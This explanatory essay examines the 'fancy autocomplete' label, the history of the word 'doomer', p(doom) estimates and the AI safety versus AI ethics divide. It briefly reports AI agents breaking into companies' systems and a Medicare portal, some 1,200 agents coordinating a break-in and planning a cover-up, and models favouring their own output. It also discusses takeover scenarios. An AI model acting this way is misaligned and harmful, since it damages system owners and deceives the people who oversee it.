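Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it's superb at spotting statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends B instructions for building one. The octopus can't follow them because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, although it might pass as B by replying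 with a compliment. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

Bender and Koller's argument depends on their definition of meaning as a set of pairs, (e, i), in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, what a speaker wants to get across by using it. Intents are usually about things outside language. Understanding is getting from e to i. Bender and Koller conclude that a system given only expressions can't work out the intents, however much text it is given.

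This sets a higher standard than knowing what words conventionally mean. Bender (2026) illustrated the difference with a short exchange in a February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*. A wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it's raining. B says yes. A takes this as advice to bring the umbrella, and B objects, "I didn't say that." They disagree about what B meant by "yes", although both know what the word means.

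The octopus in the thought experiment is assumed to be brilliant, and it fails because of what it has been given to learn from. The thought experiment is therefore no reason to think that language models are crude, though people who cite it to support the "just autocomplete" label often miss this.

Bender and Koller also suggested that simple arithmetic was beyond any pure language model. In an appendix, they gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", which it failed to complete correctly. Their prediction soon proved wrong. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, published the same year, reported that GPT-3, which had learned from text alone, got every two-digit addition in the paper's test right. One can still say that GPT-3 didn't understand the sums, in the sense of recovering anybody's intent, but that would mean addition doesn't require this kind of understanding.

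### Pictures, tools and a board game

The simplest reply to the octopus argument is that modern systems aren't in the octopus's position. Developers now train models on images as well as text, and connect them to tools. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message gets information that nobody wrote down beforehand. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that the data represented what speakers intended. Their argument was about learning from form alone, so it applies less and less to the products people call autocomplete.

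Bender's broader objection is that machines aren't designed to work out meaning jointly with people, which doesn't depend on whether they were trained on images. This objection concerns whether a machine can be a partner in conversation, but has little bearing on whether it can describe a photograph correctly or find a bug in a program.

Other researchers have challenged the argument by looking for a model of the world inside a system that learned only from form. The most convincing test used the board game Othello. As *Against LLM reductionism* recounts, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small version of GPT on records of games, which are just lists of moves, and it learned to predict legal moves. In the network's internal activity, the researchers then found a representation of which squares were occupied and by which side, though the network had never seen a board. When they altered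 that representation in the middle of a game, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This last step matters because, without it, the representation might have been a by-product that the network never used.

The Othello result is strong evidence against the view that learning from form can only yield patterns in form. But Othello has only 64 squares, and the moves completely determine the state of the board, whereas most writing leaves out nearly all of the situation it describes. A large language model may represent some subjects as neatly as an Othello board and others hardly at all.

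Researchers have also found direct evidence of planning in a language model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, examined how one of the company's Claude models wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features inside it that represent "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model still produced one word at a time, but it chose the last word first and wrote towards it, so "it only ever thinks about the next word" is false as an account of the computation. A single couplet is a modest plan, however, and the researchers' tools could trace only part of what the model was doing.

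### What the models could do by late 2026

Findings about a network's internal workings are weak evidence of how much it can achieve. Mathematics provides the evidence of ability that is hardest to explain away, because mathematicians can check a proof, and a solution to an open problem can't have been in the training data.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number of such pairs grows only a little faster than the number of points. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

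On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule for stretching and turning the vectors in a space. The problem is whether every well-behaved operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of that space within itself. Claude's paper constructs one that doesn't. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an article from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

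These results refute the label as a claim about ability, because a system that could only rearrange familiar sentences would not have found either proof. The results don't show what computation the models performed, and someone who agrees with Bender and Koller can consistently maintain that the models produced the proofs without communicative intent.

The models were much less impressive at ordinary professional work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index.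 Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also favoured their own output over better work by people.

Some of these weaknesses, such as reusing ideas and settling for the first attempt, are roughly what one would expect from autocomplete, a system that produces the likeliest continuation. Another explanation fits both the weaknesses and the models' success in mathematics. Developers can reward a model for finding a proof because a computer can check it, but no program can reliably tell which finding in a report is the key one. On this view, the weaknesses appear where later training has had the least feedback to use. Epoch's results don't decide between the two explanations, but they are evidence against inferring from the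 theorems that a model can now do any job involving thought.

### From "only autocomplete" to "not dangerous"

Calling language models "fancy autocomplete" can reassure people by suggesting that a system that only predicts text can't do much, and so can't do much harm. That reasoning would fail even if the label were accurate, because a system doesn't need intelligence to be dangerous. In 2018 and 2019, software with no understanding of what it was doing pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 Max airliners because of bad readings from a sensor. The pilots couldn't overcome it in time, and the crashes killed 346 people.

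Some people who described language models as autocomplete early on were worried about the technology. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a next-word predictor and, in the same announcement, declined to release the full model for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The short article *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete* warns that these systems pose "an existential threat to democracy" by making it cheap to aim misinformation at particular people, a use that doesn't require the system to understand what it writes.

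The inference also fails because a system trained to predict text can still act competently. Suppose a model reads the record of a computer break-in and predicts the command that the intruder will type next. If another program runs that command, adds the output to the text and has the model continue, the result is a real break-in, and the computer's owner is harmed whether or not the model was "only predicting". Companies sell agents that work this way, with software carrying out what the model writes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems, which seriously weakened the idea that text is harmless.

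A better version of the reassuring argument is that language models have a low ceiling on their ability, so they could still mislead people or fly an aeroplane into the ground, but they could hardly outwit humanity. This is a forecast about ability, and the results of 2026 count against it. Even Gary Marcus, who has said that language models are "just trying to autocomplete our sentences", doesn't find them reassuring. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that he told an audience in December 2025 that the problem with them is that "you can't really align them", meaning that nobody can reliably make them do what people want. He connected this with their lack of knowledge of the world, and so sees that weakness as part of the danger.

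Showing that a model is more than autocomplete doesn't establish that it threatens anyone's survival. A system could be very good at mathematics and never act against the people who run it. Hinton's argument that AI could cause a catastrophe also relies on the premise he gave Rothman, that a capable system may seek control because control helps with almost any goal. People who accept everything he says about prediction can still reject that premise, as Jacobin's essay on doomsaying does.

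The researchers who coined "stochastic parrot" meant it as a warning, and Bender repeated their paper's list of dangers in her 2026 lecture. She and her co-authors feared that people would trust machines that don't understand, whereas Hinton is afraid of machines that do. A government that took their side would ask who is accountable for what a chatbot writes, and one that took Hinton's would ask how to keep the system under control.

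## Who gets called a doomer, and why?

In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent. He thinks people will probably survive, but his opponents call him a doomer. They use the same word for Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who thinks that if anyone builds a machine far more capable than people, everyone will die. The word came from an earlier argument about oil.

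### From peak oil to AI

Peak oil is the point when world oil production begins to decline. In the mid-2000s, many people on web forums thought it was close, and some expected industrial civilisation to collapse soon after. JD (2005), in *150. "DICK CHENEY" PEAK OILERS*, mocked them, suggesting that commuters could sleep at the office a few nights a week and calling the whole problem "a trivial lifestyle issue". A reader commenting on November 2, 2005 used the phrase "the doomer argument" without explaining it, so other readers presumably knew it already.

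Some people called themselves doomers. In *307. Confessions of an Ex-Doomer*, the pseudonymous Doctor Doom (2006) describes finding an online argument that billions would die as oil ran short, because modern farming depends on fossil fuels. "I became a doomer," Doctor Doom writes. Some doomers were fatalists who had given up, while others were "powerdowners" who had a plan for winding down industrial society and seemed to look forward to it. Doctor Doom later decided that efficient cars, wind turbines, nuclear power and a good deal of coal could make up for the lost oil. That made Doctor Doom an "optimist", the doomers' word for anyone who didn't think collapse was inevitable.

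Others in the peak oil movement disliked the name. Resilience's *The origins of peak oil doomerism* (2006) reported that they "chafe at the label of doomer", but that many did have "an apocalyptic bent". By 2009 newspapers were using the word. Bull's *Meet The Doomers* (2009) introduced a Toronto Star feature on two survivalists and listed "the high priests of the doomer set".

In September 2018 users of the forum 4chan began sharing "Doomer", a cartoon of a young man in dark clothes who has stopped trying. It was one of several caricatures with names modelled on "boomer". A year later the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that people could no longer avert climate catastrophe, and commentary on his essay introduced the word to readers who had never seen the cartoon.

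In the climate debate, people who want action use "doomer" for those who say it is too late to act. The climatologist Michael Mann complained that "doomist" writing leads to the same inaction as denying climate change. In the AI debate, the label mostly goes to people who demand action. Readers who know the word from the climate debate may therefore assume that AI doomers have given up, which is seldom true.

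The AI sense of "doomer" probably dates from 2022, when Yudkowsky published two widely read essays on why he expected humanity to lose, and it was certainly current by early 2023. Steven Pinker's vocabulary helps to date it. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) quotes him on people "moaning about doom". In March 2023, according to *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he was writing about "the AI-ET community" (ET stands for existential threat). The same month, Scott Alexander used the word in the title of a post on why he was not as much of a doomer as some people, so he must have expected his readers to know it.

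### Three positions under one name

In its broadest sense, "doomer" is applied to anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely enough to be worth trying to prevent. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of three companies building the technology, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A large share of AI researchers are doomers in this sense. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 10 percent or more.

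A much smaller group thinks catastrophe is very probable. Yudkowsky has put the probability above 95 percent. But *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, predicts catastrophe only if someone builds superhuman AI, and the two want governments to agree on a ban.

Hardly anyone in the AI debate thinks catastrophe is unavoidable. The climate debate has clearer examples of that belief, such as the ecologist Guy McPherson, who predicted that humans would be extinct by 2026. In the AI debate, Yudkowsky came closest in April 2022, with an essay proposing that humanity should aim to die with dignity, but he measured dignity by how much a person had improved the odds of survival. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent, but he campaigns against building the AI systems he fears, which would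 be pointless if he thought nobody could prevent it.

Critics can easily refute one of these positions and appear to have refuted them all. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, avoids this by stating the target at the start: the claim that advanced AI "will almost certainly" kill everyone, and that the only rational response is therefore a long or permanent ban. Gyges thinks AI is dangerous in roughly the way physics and biology are, perhaps more so. Someone could agree with Gyges on all of this and still put the chance of extinction at 10 percent. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, is also careful, at least in the full headline, which ends "by 2030". He was answering Jacob Coxon's warning that humanity might not be here in five years, and he accepts that AI poses many real risks. The headline of Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran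 Jerry Kaplan*, doesn't specify which doomers are wrong or what they are wrong about.

### What p(doom) measures

People who worry about AI often ask one another for their "p(doom)", or probability of doom. The term started as something of an in-joke among AI researchers and spread widely in 2023. People's answers often refer to different events, so they are less comparable than they look.

| Who | Stated chance | Of what |
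| --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10 to 20% | AI wipes out humanity within thirty years |
| Scott Alexander | One in five to one in three | AI extinguishes humanity, with no date given |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Extinction by AI if development continues as it is |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Above 99% | AI destroys humanity within about a century |

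If the risk were exactly 10 percent in each of the next three decades, the risk over all thirty years would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. That is more than Hinton's highest figure, even though Hubinger sounds slightly less worried than Hinton. Some people also count outcomes in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their future, as the survey of conference researchers did, which raises their estimates.

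Even two people who mean the same thing by "doom" and give the same number can want different policies. Suppose Ann is sure that someone will build superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at nearly everything, and thinks it would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. Ben thinks there is only a 25 percent chance that anyone will build it, but an 80 percent chance that it would kill everyone if built. Both have a p(doom) of 20 percent, since 1 × 0.2 = 0.25 × 0.8. Ann will want to spend money on making the machine safe, because she thinks it's coming anyway, while Ben will want to stop anyone from building it.

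Two people who both put the risk from AI at 20 percent may also disagree about what a policy would do. One who thinks a pause by the most careful company would cut the risk to 15 percent should favour it. The other may expect the pause to raise the risk to 25 percent, because less careful companies would take the lead. In the autumn of 2026, people who were very worried about AI argued over this. Some wanted AI companies to stop at once, whether or not their rivals did, and wanted worried employees to resign. Alexander wrote against them. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, took Alexander's side, arguing that a company needs a lead over its competitors to be able to take precautions such as delaying a risky model. Decker also thinks AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years, so people with very different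 fears can support the same policy.

A person's p(doom) also leaves out how much risk they would accept for AI's benefits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, once said that the highest risk of existential catastrophe he would tolerate might be 2 percent. Someone else with his p(doom) might accept no risk, or far more than 2 percent if they thought AI would cure most diseases.

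Pinker distrusts numerical estimates of extinction risk. He calls them "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard written in the novelist's voice. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) hosted him on a podcast to discuss where the precise-sounding odds come from. The question is fair, because a weather forecaster who says "20 percent" on a hundred days can count how often it rained, and nobody can do that with extinction. But people who decline to give a number still have to decide how much precaution is justified, which requires some idea of how likely the danger is. Pinker is also making an estimate when he calls a scenario preposterous, and his is much lower than Alexander's.

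### The case against the word

Some people who worry about AI object to the word "doomer" even when the speaker means no harm. Their main complaint is that it turns an opinion into an identity. Someone who thinks extinction is likely, given the arguments they've seen, can change their mind when they see better ones, but for someone who is a doomer, that also means giving up an identity. The objectors cite the investor Paul Graham, who wrote that people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity and recommended letting as few things into it as possible.

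They also think the word creates tribes. People tend to share the opinions of those around them, so pessimists about AI already cluster together. Naming the cluster makes everyone else a "non-doomer" and turns an argument about AI into one about which group to trust. Finally, most people called doomers didn't choose the name, which sounds like "boomer", a word young people use to dismiss their elders.

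The peak-oil movement had this argument too. Around 2011 a reader who accepted the name complained to a blogger about constant talk of what doomers think. It seemed childish, the reader said, and doomers weren't all stocking up on ammunition. (The reader lived in Britain, where the law wouldn't have allowed it.)

People who use the word "doomer" usually defend it by saying that it is short, everyone understands it, and the people it describes haven't agreed on a better name. Those people used to say "AI safety", but Yudkowsky came to think that others with milder concerns had taken over the term. He promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead, which didn't catch on. One critic chose "doomer" despite considering it rude, complaining that the only alternative was inaccurate.

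People disagree about what "doomer" means, although some defend the word by saying that everyone understands it. One objector had assumed it meant somebody with a p(doom), or estimated probability of AI catastrophe, above 80 percent, but asked around at a party and heard several different definitions. In 2024 Rob Bensinger of MIRI proposed calling people "AGI-wary" if their p(doom) is between about 2 and 20 percent, "AGI-alarmed" from 20 to 80, and "AGI-grim" above that. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Few people use these terms. A critic who wants to be accurate can say "people who think extinction is likely". Objectors to "doomer" prefer a longer phrase because it makes talking about people slightly more trouble than talking about their arguments.

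The complaint that "doomer" becomes an identity is plausible, but its supporters base it on what they have noticed in conversation, not on any measurement. A kinder name, such as the commonly suggested "AI pessimist", could become an identity just as easily.

Some people have deliberately taken up the language of doom. Liron Shapira hosts the show Doom Debates. In one episode, he and Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, criticized an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They thought Amodei was far too calm for someone who expects superintelligence within a couple of years. An alarming name has some appeal for people who think politeness about extinction is part of the problem. Alexander uses the term more cautiously in "not as much of a doomer."

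### Accelerationists, decels, boosters and deniers

Opponents of the doomers have names too, and some of them are older than the AI debate.

"Accelerationist" began as a criticism. The philosopher Benjamin Noys used it around 2010 for thinkers who wanted to speed up capitalism to get beyond it, a view he rejected. (The word had appeared in Roger Zelazny's 1967 novel *Lord of Light*.) Within a few years some of those thinkers had adopted the label, and two of them published an accelerationist manifesto in 2013. They were left-wing theorists, and most of the people who now want faster AI have little in common with them.

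"E/acc", short for "effective accelerationism", was a self-description from the start. Anonymous Twitter users coined it in 2022 as a play on "effective altruism", and supporters put it after their names. The best known of them posted as "Beff Jezos", whom Forbes identified in 2023 as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Supporters believe that technological growth is good in itself and that trying to control it from above does more harm than the technology does.

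They and their allies call anyone who wants to slow AI down a "decel", short for "decelerationist" and rhyming with "incel". It has always been an insult. By the autumn of 2026 it was also awkward to use, because the companies building the most powerful models were themselves suggesting that everyone should coordinate to slow down, so the label would also apply to them.

"Booster" has gone in the opposite direction from "accelerationist". A century ago, American businessmen who promoted their home towns proudly called themselves boosters, and Sinclair Lewis made fun of them in his 1922 novel *Babbitt*. In the AI debate, mainly journalists and critics use the word, as in the "doomers and boosters" headlines of September 2026. It suggests that the person is selling something. Pinker isn't selling anything, and he has a different label. *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, a post on the writer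 Richard Hanania's site, compliments him and the economist Robin Hanson but still defines them by what they oppose, counting them among "the smartest anti-doomers alive".

"AI risk denier" is an attack borrowed from the climate debate. In an earlier argument about oil, people who feared collapse called their opponents "deniers" or "cornucopians". "Denier" implies that the evidence is already conclusive, which is true for some AI dangers but not others. Futrelle leads with a documented attack in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated a break-in and planned how to cover it up, and denying that this happened would be unreasonable. The claim that later agents will kill everyone is a forecast, so people who doubt it are not denying an established fact.

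The same kind of incident can also support the other side. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) discusses an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal and concludes that the real danger is mundane, and that the companies have made it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". Futrelle would presumably call this denial, but Korman agrees that the breach happened and matters, and disagrees about what would prevent the next one.

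### Pinker and Alexander

The exchange between Pinker and Alexander began with a complaint about name-calling. On September 20, 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate and accused him of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI because they are male and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. Pinker declined six days later, arguing that debates reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward the best put-downs.

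Pinker's distinction between attacking ideas and attacking people is a good one, but the word "doomer" blurs it. His phrase "doomer scenarios" labels ideas by the sort of person who believes them. "Extinction scenarios" would have identified the same ideas without referring to anyone's character.

Pinker and Alexander also disagree about where AI safety ends and AI doom begins. Pinker accepts that AI is dangerous and wants safeguards, which according to Robbins include making companies liable for the harm they cause. He uses "doom" for stories in which a superintelligence wipes people out, such as the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips, or the ending of *AI 2027*, where an AI releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Alexander doesn't separate the two. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* defends the companies' warnings of extinction as AI safety,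 because he sees preventing extinction as a large part of its purpose. Pinker's distinction wrongly implies that Alexander opposes sensible safety work, while Alexander's broader definition wrongly implies that Pinker opposes safety altogether.

The two men disagree less about policy than their language suggests. Robbins points out that both think AI is dangerous, both want regulation, and neither wants a ban. Robbins also reports, though, that Alexander sees only two acceptable futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Alexander would also limit computing power. But he opposes companies stopping on their own, and he gives humanity at least a two-in-three chance of survival, so he doesn't fit the description of a doomer that Gyges argues against.

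The rest of the dispute is about evidence, and some of it has been settled. Alexander reviews Pinker's record. In 2022 both joined an argument over whether larger models would learn to solve problems such as counting the trophies on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander said they would, Pinker guessed they wouldn't, and GPT-4 could do it. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially", shortly before several years of very fast improvement. This is good evidence that Pinker has underestimated what AI can do, but much weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on what a capable machine would try to do and whether people could stop it.

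Alexander also argues that it makes sense to call one AI smarter than another. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and across species. AI models that translate best also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. This is a strong answer to the claim that intelligence is only a collection of separate skills, but it doesn't address Pinker's other point, that a machine must still learn by observation and experiment, which takes time and could give people a chance to notice.

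Pinker's argument is stronger when he asks for dates. He observed on November 23 that 2027, which *AI 2027* had called the single most likely year, was about six weeks away, though he acknowledged that the median estimates were later. If 2027 passes quietly, that will count against the forecast's timing but will be little evidence about whether the danger exists. A disagreement about who will control AI's chips and power is harder to settle. According to Robbins, Pinker thinks people are protected because they supply both, while Alexander expects them to hand over control voluntarily. How much control companies and governments give to AI over the next few years will provide some evidence.

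Most of this disagreement would remain if Pinker and Alexander both gave up the word "doomer". Pinker made much the same objection in 2023, before he started using the word, when he complained that people were stacking "one dubious assumption after another". His opinion did not change when he adopted it and, as far as anyone can tell, neither did Alexander's.

The labels help explain why Alexander and Pinker, who agree about regulation, ended up discussing each other's honour. Alexander admitted that he had proposed the debate so that he could read Pinker's own words to him on a stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence, not to find the truth. Robbins's Ayn Rand declares Pinker the winner by two and a half points to one. She then tells both men that they have wasted their readers' time, because the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they disagree about.

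## Why do "AI safety" and "AI ethics" name different camps?

In a November 2022 talk on AI safety in Texas, Scott Aaronson, then new to OpenAI, said that until a few months earlier he had thought "AI safety" and "AI ethics" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", like the rival liberation fronts in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He thinks the joke is exaggerated but uncomfortably close to the truth.

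Aaronson's mistake was natural, because a newcomer can't tell from the two names that one camp worries mainly about extinction and the other mainly about things like bias. The difference comes from who used each name first, and for what.

### From "friendly AI" to "AI safety"

In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "friendly AI" for a machine that would keep the goal of benefiting people even as it rewrote itself to become more intelligent. The term sounds like it refers to manners, and it never caught on much among academic computer scientists.

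Ten years later Roman Yampolskiy proposed "AI safety engineering" as an alternative to "machine ethics", the study of how to give machines moral principles. He thought engineers should try to show that a machine is safe instead of trying to make it good. This early argument for the word "safety" was also an argument against the word "ethics", although the ethics he opposed concerned the morals of robots and had little to do with discrimination.

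*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made the term "AI safety" respectable among people who build AI in 2016. Its six authors, including Dario Amodei, wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. Their main example was a cleaning robot that might switch off its camera if it were rewarded for seeing no mess, or knock over a vase if it were in a hurry. They thought they could make their case without extreme scenarios, which tend to make the discussion vague. They also listed fairness and privacy as related problems, separate from accidents. So "AI safety" didn't have to refer to extinction in 2016, though it already tended to exclude bias.

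Money from effective altruism probably pushed the term "AI safety" towards meaning the prevention of human extinction. Many effective altruists are longtermists, who think that effects on people in the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and extinction would prevent those people from existing. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to start a research centre under Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and $30 million to OpenAI the next year. These donors cared about safety research largely because it might prevent a catastrophe, so researchers who wanted their money had a reason to describe their work as a way to prevent one.

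### Software that was already in use

Research on AI ethics grew out of complaints about software that was making decisions about people. A 2016 ProPublica report found that, among criminal defendants who did not reoffend, risk-scoring software had rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The company that sold the software replied that a high score meant much the same thing whatever the defendant's race.

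Both could be right. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, the software flags 80 percent of the future reoffenders, and 80 percent of the people it flags do reoffend, so it looks even-handed. In the first group it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, which is 20 percent of the 50 who would not have reoffended. In the second it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, which is 5 percent of the 80 who would not have reoffended. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, only a perfect predictor could make all these figures equal at once. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters most, and that is a moral decision.

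People working on such problems had been meeting at workshops since 2014, and in 2018 they got their own conference, FAccT, first called FAT* (for fairness, accountability and transparency). At its first meeting, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph misclassified up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women and under 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Another conference, AIES, for "AI, ethics, and society", began the same year. No peer-reviewed conference dealt only with safety. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the two literatures, they took the ethics papers from FAccT and AIES, but for safety they added to an earlier collection by searching the websites of labs and individual researchers.

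In July 2023 Emily Bender objected to journalists who asked her about a "schism" between the camps. She called the idea ahistorical in a post that the technology site OODA Loop republished. The history mostly supports her, because a schism divides a group that was once united, and these two groups had different founders and funders and had different examples in mind.

### The letters of 2023

Most people outside the two fields had no reason to know about this division until spring 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22, called on AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. It had 27,565 signatures by early May.

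Much of the letter could have come from the ethics camp. It warned of propaganda and lost jobs before nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and it called for regulators, outside audits, liability for harm, and watermarks on synthetic media. Its first footnote, which supports the claim that AI poses profound risks, cites both the stochastic parrots paper and Bostrom. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, signed the letter, as did Häggström and Nate Soares of MIRI.

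The letter cited the parrots paper in a footnote, and on March 31 the paper's four authors criticized the letter through DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attributed the harms of "so-called AI" to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They liked some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the dangers they thought more pressing: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

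They also wrote, in a paragraph that Axbom (2023) reposted the same day, that they were not surprised to see such a letter from "a longtermist organization" but were dismayed at how many computing professionals had signed it. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million.

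Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another critic whom the letter cited, was harder to place in one camp because she worried about both existential risk and current systems. She had co-written a paper, published at AIES, on how present-day AI could make existential risks worse. She told Reuters that AI doesn't need human-level intelligence to aggravate a danger such as climate change.

On May 30, the Center for AI Safety released a 22-word statement on extinction that mentions no harm AI has already done. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to deal with harms people were already feeling, but far more people read the statement than the press release. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) complained that the single "threadbare" sentence had turned attention away from propaganda and bias. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really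 an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply on the site of the teaching group fast.ai, argues that a malicious or reckless person using AI could probably do anything a rogue machine might do, and do it sooner. It adds that the executives who signed the statement were in the best position to use AI to gather power and wealth.

In August 2023, Brauner and Chan wrote in *Time* that people could talk about both kinds of harm (*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*). They thought this needed saying, which suggests that "AI safety" and "AI ethics" had by then come to stand for opposing sides.

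### Seven movements in one word

The remark about longtermism grew into a larger accusation. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that Torres considers a single ideology. Torres and Gebru published a long paper on TESCREAL in 2024.

| Movement | Roughly what its members think |
| --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind |
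| Extropianism | A largely libertarian form of transhumanism that flourished in the 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | Machines smarter than people will transform the world, and people should help that go well |
| Cosmism | Intelligence should spread through space |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason with less bias |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as they can |
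| Longtermism | The distant future should weigh heavily in what people do now |

Critics had already been saying that longtermism has roots in the eugenics movement, as Popular Science reported in *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. As Häggström explains it, Torres goes further and argues that safety researchers and accelerationists come from the same bundle of movements and both ultimately want superintelligence. In this view, safety researchers who now ask for a slowdown can't be trusted, because they will join the race once they think they have solved alignment.

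Some of the evidence is consistent with this. Häggström concedes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement and kept racing to develop AI. He also says that, until about 2022, talk of slowing AI down was nearly taboo among safety researchers, who feared sounding like Luddites.

People who object to the acronym say it combines separate ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believe. Bristow and colleagues add that people who use the acronym admit they don't know how many AI developers hold these views. Bristow and colleagues also borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, which is general enough for nearly everyone to accept, and a conception, which is one detailed version of it. Someone can accept the concept of AI safety but reject the conception in which building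 superintelligence is humanity's destiny.

Häggström's sharpest complaint is that Gebru and Torres quoted Geoffrey Hinton misleadingly. Hinton had said that he thought smarter machines were a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but he added that bias and discrimination were already doing harm and that people had to deal with them urgently. Gebru and Torres left out the second part, which makes him sound as if he didn't care about either problem.

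The acronym TESCREAL has some merit as intellectual history, since many of the same people did pass through several of the movements it groups together. But it is a weak reason to disbelieve a warning about AI. Hinton came to his fears after a career building neural networks, and people can consider whether he is right without ever having heard of cosmism.

### Whose word is "safety"?

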